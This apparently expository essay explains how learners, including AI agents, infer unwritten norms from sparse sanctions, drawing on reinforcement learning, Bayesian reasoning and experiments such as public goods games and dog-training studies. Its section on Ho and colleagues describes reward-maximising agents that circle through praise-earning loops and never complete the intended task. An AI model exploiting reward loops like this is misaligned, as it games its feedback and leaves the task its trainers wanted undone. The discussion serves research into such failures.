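# Learning unwritten norms from sparse sanctions and disapproval

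## What norms and sanctions are, and why learning from few signals is hard

A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. Groups write down some of their norms, as laws, contracts or signs, but leave most unstated. Newcomers learn many of the unstated ones from how members react when someone breaks them. These reactions are sanctions, a term for responses that show approval or disapproval of what someone did, from a frown to exclusion. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have written much more about why people obey norms than about how newcomers learn them. Computer scientists are now interested in the second question too, because AI agents have begun to work in communities whose rules nobody has told them.

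Suppose a new employee fries an egg in the shared kitchen at work on her second day, eats it standing at the counter, leaves the pan in the sink and heads for the door. A colleague at the table looks up and frowns, but nobody says anything.

She cannot tell from the frown alone which act it was about. The pan is the obvious candidate, but she also filled the room with the smell of frying, took a pan that may belong to someone, and walked out without a word. Even if it was the pan, she does not know the rule. Perhaps people here wash up at once, keep the sink clear, or never soak that particular pan, or perhaps the newest arrival does everyone's dishes. What she did today breaks all of these rules, but they differ on what she should do tomorrow with a mug on the counter. She also does not know whether the rule holds across the whole office, only in one team, or only for one fussy colleague.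 And the frown may have had nothing to do with her, if the man at the table had just read an annoying email. On this last difficulty, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that "a sanction, to be effective, must be recognized as such."

Ordinary sanctions are often this uninformative. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) lists silence, avoidance, withdrawn cooperation and exclusion among the usual forms, none of which identifies the rule that was broken. The rules are also numerous and local. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. Many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, also lack a practical purpose that a clever outsider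 could infer. A newcomer can therefore work out only some of the norms through general good sense.

### Norms, conventions and expectations

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context, which enough members of a community both follow and demand of each other. The demand distinguishes a norm from a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee in the kitchen is a norm because people demand it of each other. Many people there also take milk in their coffee, but that is a preference, since nobody demands it of anyone else.

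A convention is a settled answer to a coordination problem, where each person wants to do whatever the rest are doing. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions as equilibria of coordination games, meaning patterns from which nobody gains by departing alone. If the office keeps its forks in the left-hand drawer, a newcomer who puts them in the right-hand one will soon be hunting for a fork herself. The pan is different. Leaving it saves her two minutes, and the cost falls on whoever needs the sink next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, following a convention serves a person's immediate interest and following a social norm almost never does. The difference affects learning. She can discover the fork drawer by trial and error with no one else in the room, but the washing-up rule will never show itself that way. (The line does blur. Once people start to frown at misplaced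 forks, the convention has become a norm as well.)

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of social norms many later writers use, attributes compliance to two kinds of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do, for example that enough people here wash their pans. Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one should do, for example that enough people here expect me to wash mine and may sanction me if I don't. On this account, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they hold both beliefs. The newcomer can form the empirical expectation by looking in the sink, while the colleague's frown is mainly evidence about the normative one. If four dirty pans are already there when the colleague frowns, the two sources conflict, and she has some reason to wonder whether the rule is his alone.

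Sanctions can also be positive. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, counts praise, status and reputation alongside ridicule, shaming and ostracism. But people seldom receive praise for plain compliance. Nobody is congratulated for standing in line, as Malle and colleagues observe. People therefore learn norms mostly from disapproval, and "sanction" without an adjective usually means the negative kind. A sanction is third-party punishment when the violation did not harm the person imposing it. The frown would qualify if the colleague never uses the sink.

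Writers disagree about whether norms require sanctions. Bicchieri takes the usual definition of norms to imply that they may not exist without sanctions, whether from other people or from one's own guilt. Malle and colleagues think it entirely conceivable that a community could maintain a norm without ever sanctioning anyone. The disagreement affects what a newcomer has to learn. If a norm is just what a group punishes, she has learned the norm once she has learned the pattern of punishment, but if norms can exist without punishment, she has to infer them, and punishments are only part of the evidence.

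### How often people sanction each other

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, collected some of the most direct evidence on how people respond to violations outside the laboratory. They sent 257 Dutch adults a short survey every evening for two weeks, asking whether anyone had wronged them or someone else that day and how they had reacted. The participants completed 2,888 surveys and reported at least one violation in 1,236 of them, for a total of 1,468 violations (the paper's abstract gives 1,507).

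| Respondent's reaction, in Molho and colleagues | All reports | Respondent was present |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| Told someone else in the offender's absence | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| None of these | at most about 56% | at most about 54% |

Respondents could report more than one reaction, so the rows overlap and cannot be used to calculate the share of violations that drew no reaction. The last row gives only an upper limit of about 56% for that share, because gossip followed 44.1% of the reported violations.

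For a learner, the kind of reaction matters as much as its frequency. Gossip takes place behind the offender's back, and avoidance reaches the offender without a reason. In their review *Direct Punishment and Indirect Reputation-Based Tactics to Intervene Against Offenses*, Molho and Wu (2021) argue that gossip and ostracism do little to change offenders, partly because offenders cannot tell which of their behaviours provoked the response. Confrontation lets them make the link, but it was missing from almost two thirds of the cases in the diaries. Gossip does teach the people who hear it, as Molho and Wu also point out, but someone on her second day probably doesn't hear it.

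Each diary entry records what one person did, and another witness may have spoken up, so the chance that an offender hears from somebody is higher than 35%. Other features of the study tend to inflate the figures. Respondents who saw several violations in a day reported the one they found most important, and Molho and colleagues warn that keeping the diary may have made people notice and intervene more.

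Confrontation is even rarer among strangers. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged small and large violations in public and found that bystanders reprimanded the violator in 14 to 15% of 404 cases. Molho and Wu cite two other experiments, one on theft in a laboratory and one on littering in a public space, in which about a quarter of witnesses intervened. People may also think it right to keep quiet. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked participants how appropriate it is to confront, gossip about, avoid or ignore a norm-breaker. Participants in most countries rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response to minor violations, according to Stockholm University's *Gossip punishes Swedes who violate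 social norms*.

The evidence suggests that people do not speak up more about the violations that matter most, and may speak up less. Bystanders in the field experiment felt angrier about the large violation but did not reprimand it more often. In the diaries, the more morally wrong respondents judged an act, the less likely they were to confront the person and the more likely they were to gossip about or avoid them. Respondents were also more likely to confront people they valued. Molho and colleagues did not study newcomers, but if the pattern carries over, a new employee whom nobody in the office cares about yet should expect fewer explanations and more avoidance.

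Disapproval becomes even scarcer when nearly everyone complies with a norm, because there are few violations to disapprove of. If everyone obeys a prohibition, a learner has nothing to observe. Malle and colleagues conclude that a learner who depends on disapproval has to commit or witness a violation before she can learn that the act is prohibited.

Following a norm and working out what it is are separate abilities. *NormGym* (2026) places an AI agent as a newcomer in a simulated community with unwritten rules. Strong models mostly followed the norms once told what they were, but struggled to infer them from what members did and sanctioned, even though the sanctions were public and immediate.

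### Tools for describing the learner

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The agent finds itself in some situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is just a number, negative if the outcome is bad. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation, for instance "after cooking, leave the pan nine times in ten". To learn is to change the policy so that total reward over time goes up. (Developers train language models with a relative of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) A simple learner keeps an estimate of what each action brings and corrects it after every try:

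new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the pan is worth +1 in saved time, a frown −5, and washing up 0. If a share *p* of abandoned pans draw a frown, leaving the pan is worth 1 − 5*p* on average, and the estimate fluctuates around that value. The average falls below zero, the value of washing up, only when *p* exceeds one fifth. At the reprimand rate that Balafoutas and colleagues found among strangers, this kind of learner would keep leaving pans.

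A learner isn't told which action a reward is for. If the frown comes at two o'clock, the learner has to decide how much of it was a response to the pan at noon and how much to the borrowed mug or the loud phone call since. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Its counterpart in the study of norms is attribution, working out which feature of a behaviour drew the sanction.

The colleague is learning as well. In a game with several learning agents, each agent has its own policy and its own reward, which depends partly on what the others do. Frowning is one of the colleague's possible actions, and because it is briefly awkward for him, he may stop doing it if pans keep appearing. The newcomer is therefore adapting to people who are also adapting to her, so what she learned last month may no longer hold.

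Probability theory supplies the other tool. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 3, a 25% belief, that the office has a rule about washing up at once. Colleagues would frown at 30% of abandoned pans if the rule existed, and at 5% if it did not, out of bad temper. The ratio for a frown is 6, so one frown raises her odds to 2 to 1, a 67% belief. If the next pan draws no reaction, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, about 0.74, and her belief falls only to about 60%, because colleagues would let most abandoned pans pass even if the rule existed.

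By the same arithmetic, a frown at a pan in the sink can't help her choose between "wash up at once" and "keep the sink clear". Both rules make the frown equally likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a hundred such frowns would leave her as undecided as before. One frown at a pan left on the counter would help her more, because only "wash up at once" forbids leaving it there.

People's judgements move in the directions Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) showed 200 Americans a diner who left a tray on the table and a pedestrian who dropped litter. Seeing the violation lowered participants' belief that a norm existed, and seeing a bystander object raised it again.

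### Four views of what the frown does

On the reward view, she learns from the frown by the same process as from any other unpleasant outcome, and leaves fewer pans. On the message view, she interprets the frown by asking what the colleague meant her to understand. On the evidence view, she treats the frown, the state of the sink and everything else people there do as evidence about a rule the office shares. On the enforcement view, the norm consists in what the office reliably sanctions. Normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to behaviours and adjust, therefore has to include knowing when to frown at the next person who leaves a pan.

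## The view that sanctions teach as rewards and penalties do

On the reward view, people learn not to leave a dirty pan in the sink the same way they learn not to grab a hot one, because a frown also hurts a little. The newcomer only has to find her colleague's frown unpleasant and connect it with leaving the pan there. She does not need to grasp that the office has a norm or wonder what her colleague meant.

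The main attraction of this view is its simplicity. Rats, toddlers and software all learn from the outcomes of their actions, and if the same process can also produce norm-following, we don't need to suppose that humans have a separate faculty for it. The view also fits norms that people follow but cannot state. Few people could say how much eye contact to make with their boss, but a person could learn the right amount from a series of slightly uncomfortable conversations.

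### Three frowns, step by step

In symbols, the simple learner's correction after each try is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the estimate, r the reward and α the learning rate. The difference r − V is called the prediction error: how much better or worse things went than the learner expected.

With the same values as before (+1 for the saved time, −5 for a frown, 0 for washing up), leaving a pan and getting a frown gives a total of −4. The newcomer comes from an office where nobody minded unwashed pans, so her estimate for leaving one starts at 1. Her learning rate is 0.2.

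| Event | r | r − V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frown | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Second frown | −4 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Third frown | −4 | −3.2 | −1.44 |

Each frown changes her estimate less than the one before, because she has begun to expect it. After the second, washing up looks better to her than leaving the pan, so she leaves it again, and gets a third frown, only if she is in a hurry or wants to see whether anything has changed.

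If she leaves four more pans and nobody reacts, her estimate climbs back to zero. A learner of this kind treats each silence as a small success, so when most violations pass without comment, she tends to lose what she learned from the frowns. But if she washes up every time after the second frown, she never discovers how rare frowns are, and her estimate stays at −0.8. Two frowns in her first week could therefore give her a lasting habit, while the same two spread over a year might not.

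### Heyes's case against a special faculty

Many researchers who study human evolution think that people are born with mental mechanisms for norms. In Sripada and Stich's 2006 version, one innate mechanism identifies the local norms and works out what they require, and another stores them and makes people want to follow them and punish those who don't. Supporters point out that norms exist in every human culture, that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it, and that people pay to punish cheats even in anonymous games.

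In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes (2023) proposes to do without most of this machinery. One reason is that Heyes thinks the field, if it treats norms as rules in the head, has not explained what a rule is when nobody has spoken it or written it down. Heyes therefore starts from three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing and commenting. On this account, complying and enforcing begin with processes that people share with many other species and use for many other purposes.

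Enforcement looks like the hard case for this view because it seems to require understanding the rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains it by the fact that people and other animals tend to like familiar things and dislike surprises. Behaviour that adults approve of is more common, so a child finds it more familiar. Someone who sees familiar conduct feels good and treats the person well, and someone who sees odd conduct feels bad and is less friendly. The colleague in the kitchen may have frowned because he doesn't usually see a pan there. Heyes cites experiments in which researchers used unrelated videos to change people's moods, and happy participants then donated more and punished less than angry ones. These results support the step from feeling bad to punishing, but they don't show that unfamiliar conduct is what usually makes punishers feel bad.

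Heyes only partly supports the reward view. In Heyes's account, explicit thinking about norms depends on a "cognitive gadget", a skill that children build from reasoning and from thinking about other minds, with help from the people around them. Heyes also presents the theory as one to test against the older theory, not as settled.

One reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, raises the possibility that Heyes's definition is too broad. Female fruit flies that watch another female mate come to prefer males of the same colour as her mate, and the preference spreads to become a local tradition. If conformity through social learning is enough for normativity, the flies have norms. This is more a problem for the definition than for the account of learning. A defender of the reward view can accept that flies and office workers learn in similar ways and still say that only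 the office workers have norms, because only they demand compliance from each other.

### What sanctions do to people's behaviour

The standard laboratory evidence comes from public goods games. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens per round. A player could keep each token or contribute it to a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each contributed token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their tokens, but each player earned more by keeping their own.

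The students played ten rounds in this form. In another ten, they saw what the others had given and could then pay to punish them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. Players could not give reasons for punishing, and each learned only the total number of points they had received.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
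| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The reward view predicts that people who have just been punished will change what they did, and most did. In the groups that stayed together, players who had held something back were punished 125 times, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the reshuffled groups, they gave more in 78% of 368 cases. Some of the increase in the stable groups would probably have happened anyway, because contributions there were rising.

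These conditions favour the reward view, however, because a player did only one thing before being punished, which was to pick a number, so there was hardly anything else to blame. The simple update also cannot explain one of the game's results. When students who had played ten rounds without punishment learned that it was now possible, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been punished. A learner that relied only on V ← V + α(r − V) would have raised its contributions only after a penalty. A defender of the view can plausibly reply that the students generalised from penalties they had experienced earlier in life, but then most of the learning took place outside the experiment.

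More recent work also finds that punishment changes behaviour, though the effect looks smaller. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying features such as group size, length and whether players could talk. In the main set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. People gave so much without punishment that there was less room for improvement than in Zurich. The effect on a standardised measure of group earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Punishment can change how members behave and still leave the group poorer, because it costs both the punisher and the punished.

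Approval seems to work similarly. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and trained a program to detect moral outrage in them. When the likes and shares users received for outrage doubled, they expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. Feedback above a user's recent average, a positive prediction error, predicted more outrage the next day, which fits the update rule. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, which also fits the rule if their estimates had already settled. Feedback below the average predicted less outrage among politically engaged users but not in the other sample. Brady and colleagues suggest that a missing like is easy to overlook. If so, people may also overlook the subtler kinds of disapproval.

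Tweet histories cannot show what caused what, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a new network and then chose, thirty times, whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet, aiming to collect likes. In the first experiment, outrage always earned more likes on average, and participants gradually chose it more often. But those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed chose outrage on their first post, at odds of about five to one, because they had learned the norm from the feed before receiving any likes. The likes that followed mostly confirmed what they had already learned. They also responded less to those likes, perhaps in part because they had less room to change.

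### Learning agents and a poisonous berry

Unlike human participants, simulated agents can start with no knowledge of norms, which makes them a cleaner test of what reward learning can do by itself. An early and much-discussed example is the berry game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020). A later version of the paper appeared in PNAS in 2022.

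Eight agents, each controlled by a small neural network, move around a grid and eat berries that keep growing back. The berries come in 24 types, each a different colour, and one type is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats it, and from then on every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has almost no way to tell which one was poisonous.

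Agents can also fire a punishing beam at each other. The user loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In the version without rules, agents never have a reason to fire it. In the other versions, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. Anyone who hits an unmarked agent receives nothing and still loses 20.

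Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The third added a silly rule, meaning an enforced norm whose content does not directly affect anyone's welfare.

| Condition | Forbidden berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Soon stopped punishing, and never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Learned to punish marked agents, then to eat fewer forbidden berries; some populations later relapsed into punishing unmarked ones |
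| Important rule plus silly rule | The poisonous one and one harmless one | Avoided poison better, and did not relapse |

The important rule helps because it moves the penalty closer to the act. An agent that might never connect a poisonous berry with poor meals 100 steps later can connect it with losing 35 points soon after eating. No agent has to understand the poison. But agents learn from the penalty only if it arrives reliably, and at first it doesn't because they are still learning how to punish. They first stop hitting unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones. Avoiding the forbidden berry becomes worthwhile only after that.

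The silly rule speeds up the middle step. With two forbidden berries, more agents are marked early on, and the others get more practice at spotting and hitting them. The skill is the same whichever berry caused the mark, so practice on the harmless berry also makes punishment for the poisonous one more dependable. In the later stages, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. (An earlier model credited silly rules with a different benefit, as evidence of whether a group still enforces its important ones.)

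Agents with the silly rule spent less time poisoned throughout training, but their group's total score was clearly higher only in the middle. Every correct punishment lowers the group's score by 20 points, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry prevents no harm. The advantage tended to be larger when there were more types of berry or the poison took longer to work, though not with every increase.

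Köster and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in applying the game to unwritten norms, which is that the environment itself identified violations. The program decided which berries were forbidden, marked offenders with a different colour and rewarded whoever hit them. The agents never had to infer the rule from each other's reactions, whereas a newcomer in NormGym does. In an office kitchen, no visible mark identifies someone who has left a pan, and a colleague who frowns gets no bonus. The berry game does show that reward learning alone can produce both obedience and enforcement once something else has determined what counts as a violation.

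### People who dislike punishment and do not learn from it

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that people who dislike a punishment equally can differ in how well they learn from it. If sanctions teach by being unpleasant, such people should learn about equally well. In the study's computer game, 135 psychology students clicked on two equally rewarding planets to earn points. After a while, clicks on one planet had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points, while the other planet attracted only a harmless ship.

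By the end, 43 students had learned to favour the safe planet, and 92 had not. The two groups disliked losing points equally, and both knew which ship was dangerous. Most of the 92 had failed to work out which planet brought it. A newcomer makes the same mistake if she hates being frowned at and recognises a frown, but wrongly thinks it was about the smell of frying. The students had two acts to choose between and nine minutes of repeated punishment to learn from, which is far more help than a newcomer gets in most offices.

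Later studies looked for the cause. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), changing the delay between the click and the ship made no significant difference. Zeng, Park and colleagues repeated the game with 267 people from 24 countries in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (2025). Before the last round, they told the players which planet attracted the pirates. Seventy people had already worked it out. Another 126 had not, and switched to the safe planet as soon as they knew. The remaining 71 changed much less, even though they had passed a test on the information, and they still rated their choices as sensible. Of the 128 people who played again six months later, most fell into the same group as before.

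In the same study, half the participants met pirates often and lost little each time, while the other half met them rarely and lost a lot. Zeng and colleagues set the losses so that both groups lost the same amount on average per click on the bad planet. Frequent, mild punishment taught more people to avoid the planet. A community that ignores most violations and then punishes one harshly may therefore teach less than one that regularly expresses mild disapproval, even if the sanctions are equally unpleasant in total.

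Defenders of the reward view can fairly reply that rodents fail in the same way. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* traced rodents' persistence in a punished act to the same inability to connect the act with the penalty. One would expect this if people and rodents share a general learning process with a general weakness. Credit assignment has always been part of reinforcement learning, and any trial-and-error learner does worse when the link between act and outcome is hard to detect. On this reply, the results from the 92 students show that reward learning is often slow and sometimes fails, which is also true of how people learn norms.

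The reply does not account for the 126 people who changed course after reading a few sentences. Under the update rule, V changes only when a reward or penalty arrives, so reading a sentence cannot change it. A defender can extend the theory by giving the learner a model of which act leads to what, so that new information changes the model and the model changes the values. Reinforcement learning researchers do build such agents. But a learner of that kind uses a frown as information about what caused it, so she learns from more than how much it hurts. The pirates were also not trying to teach anyone, whereas a colleague who frowns at a pan may well want the newcomer to know why.

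## The view that sanctions are messages to be interpreted

On the message view, the newcomer interprets her colleague's frown much as she would a remark. The frown may also be unpleasant, but what she learns from it depends on what she thinks he meant. If she decides he meant that people here wash their own pans, she can follow that norm later, whether or not he is in the room.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people learn from evaluative feedback by working out what the teacher thinks of the act. Evaluative feedback is reward or punishment that one agent gives another to change its future behaviour. They argue that a learner who merely tried to collect praise and avoid scolding would often learn the wrong thing.

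### Behaviour that outlasts praise

In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student doesn't like them at first, but he keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work.

The simple reward learner would gradually lose what praise had taught him as later sentences went unpraised, just as the effect of a frown fades when later pans go unpunished. Psychologists call this extinction. At a learning rate of 0.2, only about a tenth of the effect of praise would remain after ten unpraised sentences.

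Ho and colleagues also cite studies of children. Boys aged 8 to 11 who had learned through praise or scolding whether to donate money they had won still followed that lesson two weeks later. Three months after the rewards ended, children who had been given stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. The vegetable study is weaker support than it looks, because stickers worked too and the children may have just got used to the taste.

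The argument is also better suited to praise than to frowns, because a reward learner who stops leaving pans after two frowns can keep the habit without any message. For disapproval, the more telling case is a learner who knows that the person who disapproved has left. Ho and colleagues ask why a girl whose father scolds her for jumping on the bed doesn't start again as soon as he goes out. Four- and five-year-olds do often stick to their mother's rules about toys in her absence, and they do so more when her discipline has been mild and infrequent. (That is only a correlation, and easygoing children may need less discipline to begin with.)

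To explain how a message could have this effect, Ho and colleagues separate reward, an experience such as the taste of honey, from value, the learner's estimate of what an act will bring. On the reward view, praise is another pleasant experience from which the learner has to work out values. On the message view, the teacher uses praise to tell her his estimate of the act's value, which she can adopt directly. When the praise stops, she has no reason to lower her estimate, because nobody has told her she was wrong. She may also adopt the teacher's tastes, as the student does when he starts to enjoy clear sentences for their own sake.

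A learner who asks what the teacher meant can also learn more from a single response. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a kitchen chair, from which he could reach the counter and then a knife. If he learns only that climbing this chair brings scolding, he may look for another way up, but if he asks why she scolded him, he can work out that the counter and the knife are forbidden too. Similarly, suppose the newcomer's colleague frowns as she reaches for her coat. Since nobody in the office objects to coats, she can infer that he probably minds her leaving without washing up.

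### A learner that goes round in circles

Ho and colleagues' other main argument is that ordinary praise can lead a reward maximiser badly astray. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to take two steps along a path and then go into the house. She praises it (+1) after each step and scolds it (−1) if it jumps back to the start. She means each response as a comment on the move the dog has just made. But a dog that adds up the responses finds that a lap of two steps and a jump back brings

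1 + 1 − 1 = 1

and that it can run as many laps as it likes. If entering the house earns another +1 and ends the session, a dog that goes straight in collects 3, and one that runs ten laps first collects 13. With no limit on the session, the dog does best never to go in.

A dog that cares less about the future may behave better. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, circling forever is worth about 4.0 and going straight in is worth about 2.7. If each step of delay halves the value, circling is worth about 1.4 and going straight in is worth 1.75, so the dog does what the trainer wants.

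If the dog values later rewards as much as early ones, the trainer can prevent circling only if no loop has a positive total. One method is to give each position a score that rises towards the house, say 0, 1 and 2, and to reward or punish the dog by the change in score. Each step forward still earns +1, but the jump back now earns −2, so the lap totals zero. Every other loop also totals zero, because the dog always finishes on the score it started with. Computer scientists have known this solution since the 1990s, and a program can apply it easily. A human trainer, however, would have to match her scolding to every possible wrong move, and Ho and colleagues argue that the number of responses soon becomes unreasonable as the task grows.

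People could create the same problem in the office kitchen. If the newcomer's colleagues thanked her whenever she washed a pan and didn't mind when she dirtied one, a reward maximiser in her position would keep dirtying pans so that it could wash them and be thanked.

### Training virtual dogs

Researchers can also use loops to find out how people think of the rewards they give. A trainer who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid profitable loops, or at least remove them once a learner begins to exploit them, while a trainer who thinks of rewards as comments has no reason to worry about loops. Ho, Littman and colleagues introduced this test in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), and Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

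Participants trained a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying out of a garden that filled the other four tiles. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

The researchers compared two models of how a learner might use these responses. The reward maximiser looks for whichever moves bring the highest total over time. The other learner assumes that the trainer has a particular way of behaving in mind, called the target policy, and tries to infer it with Bayes' rule:

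P(policy | responses) ∝ P(policy) × P(response 1 | move 1, policy) × P(response 2 | move 2, policy) × …

In the version they built, a response of strength *f* multiplies the odds that the move was correct by e^(2*f*). A treat multiplies the odds by about 7.4, praise multiplies them by about 2.7, and a scolding divides them by about 2.7. If the trainer does nothing, the odds don't change. This learner has no reason to do laps, because it is trying to find out what the trainer wants and gains nothing from the praise itself.

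In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single moves, each by a different dog. The researchers added up what a dog would have earned on a six-step loop that leaves the path, crosses the garden and returns to the start. On average, the total was clearly positive. 36 of the 39 participants had made at least one loop worth running, by their own judgements of which mixtures of treats and scoldings a dog would like. Some participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the message model predicts. Neither model had predicted that a group of about the same size would reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so that a reward maximiser could have earned praise just by pacing back and forth.

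Participants might have stopped rewarding each step once the dog knew the route, so in two further experiments they trained a single dog over several "days". The dog's progress followed a script, and after some perfect days it walked the loop.

| Experiment, in Ho and colleagues | Perfect days before the loop | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dogs, one move each | – | +1.20 |
| One improving dog, 37 participants | 2 | +0.67 |
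| One improving dog, 41 participants | 7 | +0.19, not reliably above zero |

The last row gives the reward view some support. People cut back on praise as a learner improves, and after a week of perfect behaviour this loop no longer reliably gave a net reward. But people were still rewarding the individual steps, and they could have removed the loop much sooner if they had wanted to.

In the final three experiments, 540 people trained programs that actually learned from their responses. Some programs maximised reward and others inferred the target policy. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they reliably got only the second kind into the house. The reward maximisers stayed outside collecting praise, and participants did not respond by praising them less. In simulations, all the reward maximisers learned the task from an artificial trainer that rewarded only entering the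 house and punished walking backwards or into the garden, but participants didn't train them that way. Participants made the same mistake when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

### Punishments that do no harm

If a punishment teaches by sending the offender a message, it shouldn't have to hurt much. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in four experiments, reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. Participants expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless kind. They also readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they thought people would learn more when the message was easy to work out. A frown does almost no harm, but a newcomer can't always work out what it means.

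Different punishments for the same act may also carry different messages. Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, distinguish punishments meant to harm the offender from punishments meant to undo what the offender did. Calling the newcomer back to wash the pan undoes her act, whereas leaving her out of Friday's lunch punishes her as a person. In the first of three studies, participants thought offenders were more likely to change for the better after punishments that undo the act.

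The other two studies looked at offenders who mistook a punishment aimed at them for one aimed at undoing the act, or the reverse. Participants' predictions depended more on what the offender believed than on the punisher's intention or the actual punishment. Participants' judgements of what the offender had learned helped to explain those predictions. If participants are right, a colleague who only wants the sink cleared can still teach the newcomer that he dislikes her.

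All seven studies are about what people expect punishment to do. Those expectations matter because they influence which punishments people choose. But people could be wrong about what works, as parents and managers often are.

### How machine-learning researchers responded

Computer scientists met the same difficulties when they let people train software. At first they assumed that algorithms that learn well from points in a game would learn as well from human praise and scolding. According to Ho and colleagues, this mostly failed. An early example is Cobot, a social software agent that Isbell and colleagues presented in 2001. People often stopped giving feedback once an agent had learned what they wanted, and an algorithm that maximises reward then gradually unlearns it. Almost every time, trainers also created loops of actions that an agent could repeat to keep collecting reward.

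One remedy was to make the learner short-sighted, like the dog that halves each later reward. Knox and Stone found that agents which care only about immediate reward can learn from human trainers where far-sighted ones fail. In TAMER, Knox and Stone's training method, the agent treats human feedback as a judgement to predict. Before each move, it estimates how the person would rate each option and picks the highest-rated. After two steps along the path, such an agent predicts a scolding for jumping back and praise for going in, so it goes in. But an agent that considers only the next rating can't use what it has learned to plan ahead.

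In 2014, Loftin and colleagues went further towards the message view by building learners that used feedback to infer what the trainer was trying to teach. Another method, COACH, takes into account that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. A trainer may praise a beginner for a step but not praise an expert for the same step, much as participants in the dog experiments praised correct steps less as the dog improved. An agent that allows for this need not treat fading praise as a sign that the step has become a mistake.

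These methods show that a machine learns better from people when its designers assume those people are commenting on its behaviour, but they don't show that humans learn the same way.

### Whether learners read sanctions as messages

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave open whether learners take rewards as comments, because the learners were cartoons. They argue indirectly that children and dogs probably do, since people evidently succeed in teaching them with rewards, and the experiments suggest that people use rewards as comments. But the short-sighted dog in the worked example also went into the house, without understanding anything about its trainer. Real learners also have other reasons not to run laps, such as tiredness, boredom and wanting to get indoors, which the experiments left out.

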